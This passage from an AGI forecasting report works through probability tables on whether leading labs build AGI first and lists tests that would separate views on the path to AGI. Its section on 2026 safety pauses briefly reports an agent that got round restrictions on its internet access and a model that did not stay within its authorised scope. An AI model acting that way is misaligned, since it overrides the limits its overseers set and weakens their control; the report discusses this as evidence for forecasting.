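| View of the path | Leading labs first | AGI by 2035 | AGI from 2036 to 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
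| A few inventions are missing | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| AGI needs a new foundation | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

With the original weights, the chance that a leading lab builds AGI by 2035 is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.34. Dividing this by 0.45, the chance that anyone builds AGI by then, gives a 75 per cent chance that a leading lab built it if it arrives by 2035. The same calculation gives 55 per cent if AGI arrives between 2036 and 2075.

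The labs are no less likely to build AGI on any given path in the later period. Their overall share falls because AGI is more likely to have needed little that was new if it arrives early. If AGI comes by 2035, there is a 53 per cent chance that scaling was enough and an 8 per cent chance that it took a new foundation. If it comes later, those figures are 16 and 43 per cent. The example also favours the labs by assuming that they keep their strength for 40 years, although two of the four largest projects in GCRI's 2020 survey have already closed.

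Quick copying by rivals would do little to change this. According to the AI Futures Project, the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones on the Epoch index. A company that copies every step seven months late will not reach AGI first unless the leader stops or the follower finds the last step itself. The follower has a better chance if AGI still requires a few inventions, because it could catch up on everything else and then need only one idea. Copying may also become harder. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried about AI speeding up research in private, where rivals couldn't see the results.

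Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a bigger threat to the labs. A start-up that discovers how to make an LLM keep learning could add its method to an open model instead of training its own. If this lowered the labs' chance of building AGI from 0.70 to 0.50 in the case where a few inventions are missing, their share of early arrivals would fall from 75 to 67 per cent. The start-up would still need enough compute to run and improve the modified model, and the labs would try to buy the start-up.

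Governments could control AGI without building it. A state might demand early access to a company's model or steal it, and the AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic's and OpenAI's security can yet withstand today's AI agents. In either case the lab would still have built AGI first, so its 75 per cent share would be the same, but readers could no longer tell from that figure who could use the system.

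*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. If governments behaved this way, the leading labs would be the obvious targets, and AGI might arrive later and be built somewhere else. The result depends on the model's payoffs, and Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the players account for shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) questions how much being first matters and argues that the United States should concentrate on spreading AI through its economy.

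A new method that is cheap to develop would reduce the labs' chance of building AGI first the most. Suppose AGI needs a new foundation that runs on a few hundred chips, so the labs' chance of finding it first is 0.10 instead of 0.30. Their overall chance of building AGI first then falls from 75 to 73 per cent if it arrives by 2035, and from 55 to 47 per cent if it arrives later. The discovery might also come sooner, because many more groups could afford to try. If that raised the chance of AGI by 2035 on this path from 0.15 to 0.40, the labs' chance of being first, given arrival by 2035, would drop to 65 per cent. The rule that early arrival favours incumbents therefore depends partly on new methods being slow and expensive to develop.

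### Observations that would separate the views

A test helps to choose between the views only if they predict different results. These would be more informative than another record on a familiar benchmark:

| Observation | Scaling suffices | A few inventions are missing | AGI needs a new foundation | No present method can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with fixed weights and saved notes spends six months in an unfamiliar job | It improves about as much as a new employee | It falls behind until someone adds continual learning | It falls behind even with such additions | Neither LLMs nor their rivals keep up |
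| Developers add compute for two years but no new kind of training | The Epoch index rises as fast as before | It slows, then recovers with the next invention | It slows, and each addition helps less | It slows for good |
| A test appears in a format that no developer has seen | First scores rise with each generation of models | They rise, except where the test requires long learning | They stay low until developers train on the format | They stay low for every kind of system |
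| Researchers train an LLM and a rival design with equal compute at several scales | The LLM keeps its lead | An LLM with additions wins | The rival gains more from each increase and overtakes | Both level off below human ability |

The six-month job is the most informative of these tests, because it measures what people want from an employee, and being good at short puzzles isn't enough to finish it. It is also slow, and few companies would publish a failure. The comparison at equal compute could tell the rival designs apart. LeCun would expect a JEPA to pull ahead, while Sutton would expect an agent that learned from reward to do so. Chollet would focus more on data than on compute, and would expect a system that writes programs to need far fewer examples.

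Past results on new formats are ambiguous. The leading models failed ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, as the new-foundation view would predict, but Astra did far better six months later. Supporters of scaling can attribute the improvement to the newer model, while critics can attribute it to practice on similar games. To settle this, someone would have to keep a series of formats secret and release one with each generation of models.

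A single failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The ability had looked absent, but a change in prompting was enough to produce it. Repeated failures by many teams using many harnesses would be much stronger evidence that something is missing.

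Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners abandon the assumptions behind late dates: agents that complete software projects of several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both would be strong evidence against the view that LLMs need replacing. They would be weaker evidence on whether scaling was enough or the labs had added a few inventions, since the labs might not reveal which.

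### How safety pauses complicate the evidence

A slowdown would normally be evidence against scaling, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their own work deliberately. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

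These pauses were short, and by November ARC Prize was already listing results for GPT-6.2. On a chart of scores by date, a longer pause could easily look the same as a technical limit. If a lab's models normally gain 14 points a year on the Epoch index and the lab stops work for three months, the gain for that year is about 10.5 points.

In the worked example, a year without the expected improvement lowered the chance of AGI by 2035 from 45 to 37 per cent. But if the labs had paused for most of that year, little improvement would be likely on every view. If its probabilities on the four views were, say, 0.90, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.98, the weights would hardly change and the total would fall only to 44 per cent. The lost time belongs in the column that gives the chance of AGI by 2035 on each view. If a long pause cut those chances to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.14 in the first three rows, the total would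 fall to 40 per cent even though the forecaster had learned nothing about the path.

Researchers can separate the two causes by plotting capability against training compute rather than the date. If the next model is as capable as expected for its compute, the method still works and the lab merely started late. Researchers can also look at companies that didn't pause, and at whether progress returns to its old rate after the pause. All of this requires compute figures that the labs seldom publish.

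A pause can still indicate a technical problem with controlling AI. If developers can't make a capable agent stay within its instructions, they can't leave it to work alone, however well it writes code. Halstead thinks such problems could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. More compute might not solve them, in which case developers would still need a few inventions to control AI, rather than to make it more intelligent.

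The published forecasts differ in how they treat a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause could not prove them wrong. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates have no such condition, so their forecasters have to account for the chance of a pause. Someone planning for when AGI will actually arrive has to adjust the AI Futures Project's dates for a possible pause before comparing them with the others.

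A pause could also affect who builds AGI first. Two weeks would make little difference to a seven-month lead, but a seven-month pause would erase it if the Chinese developers kept working. They might slow down too, though, if they had been relying on copying American models.
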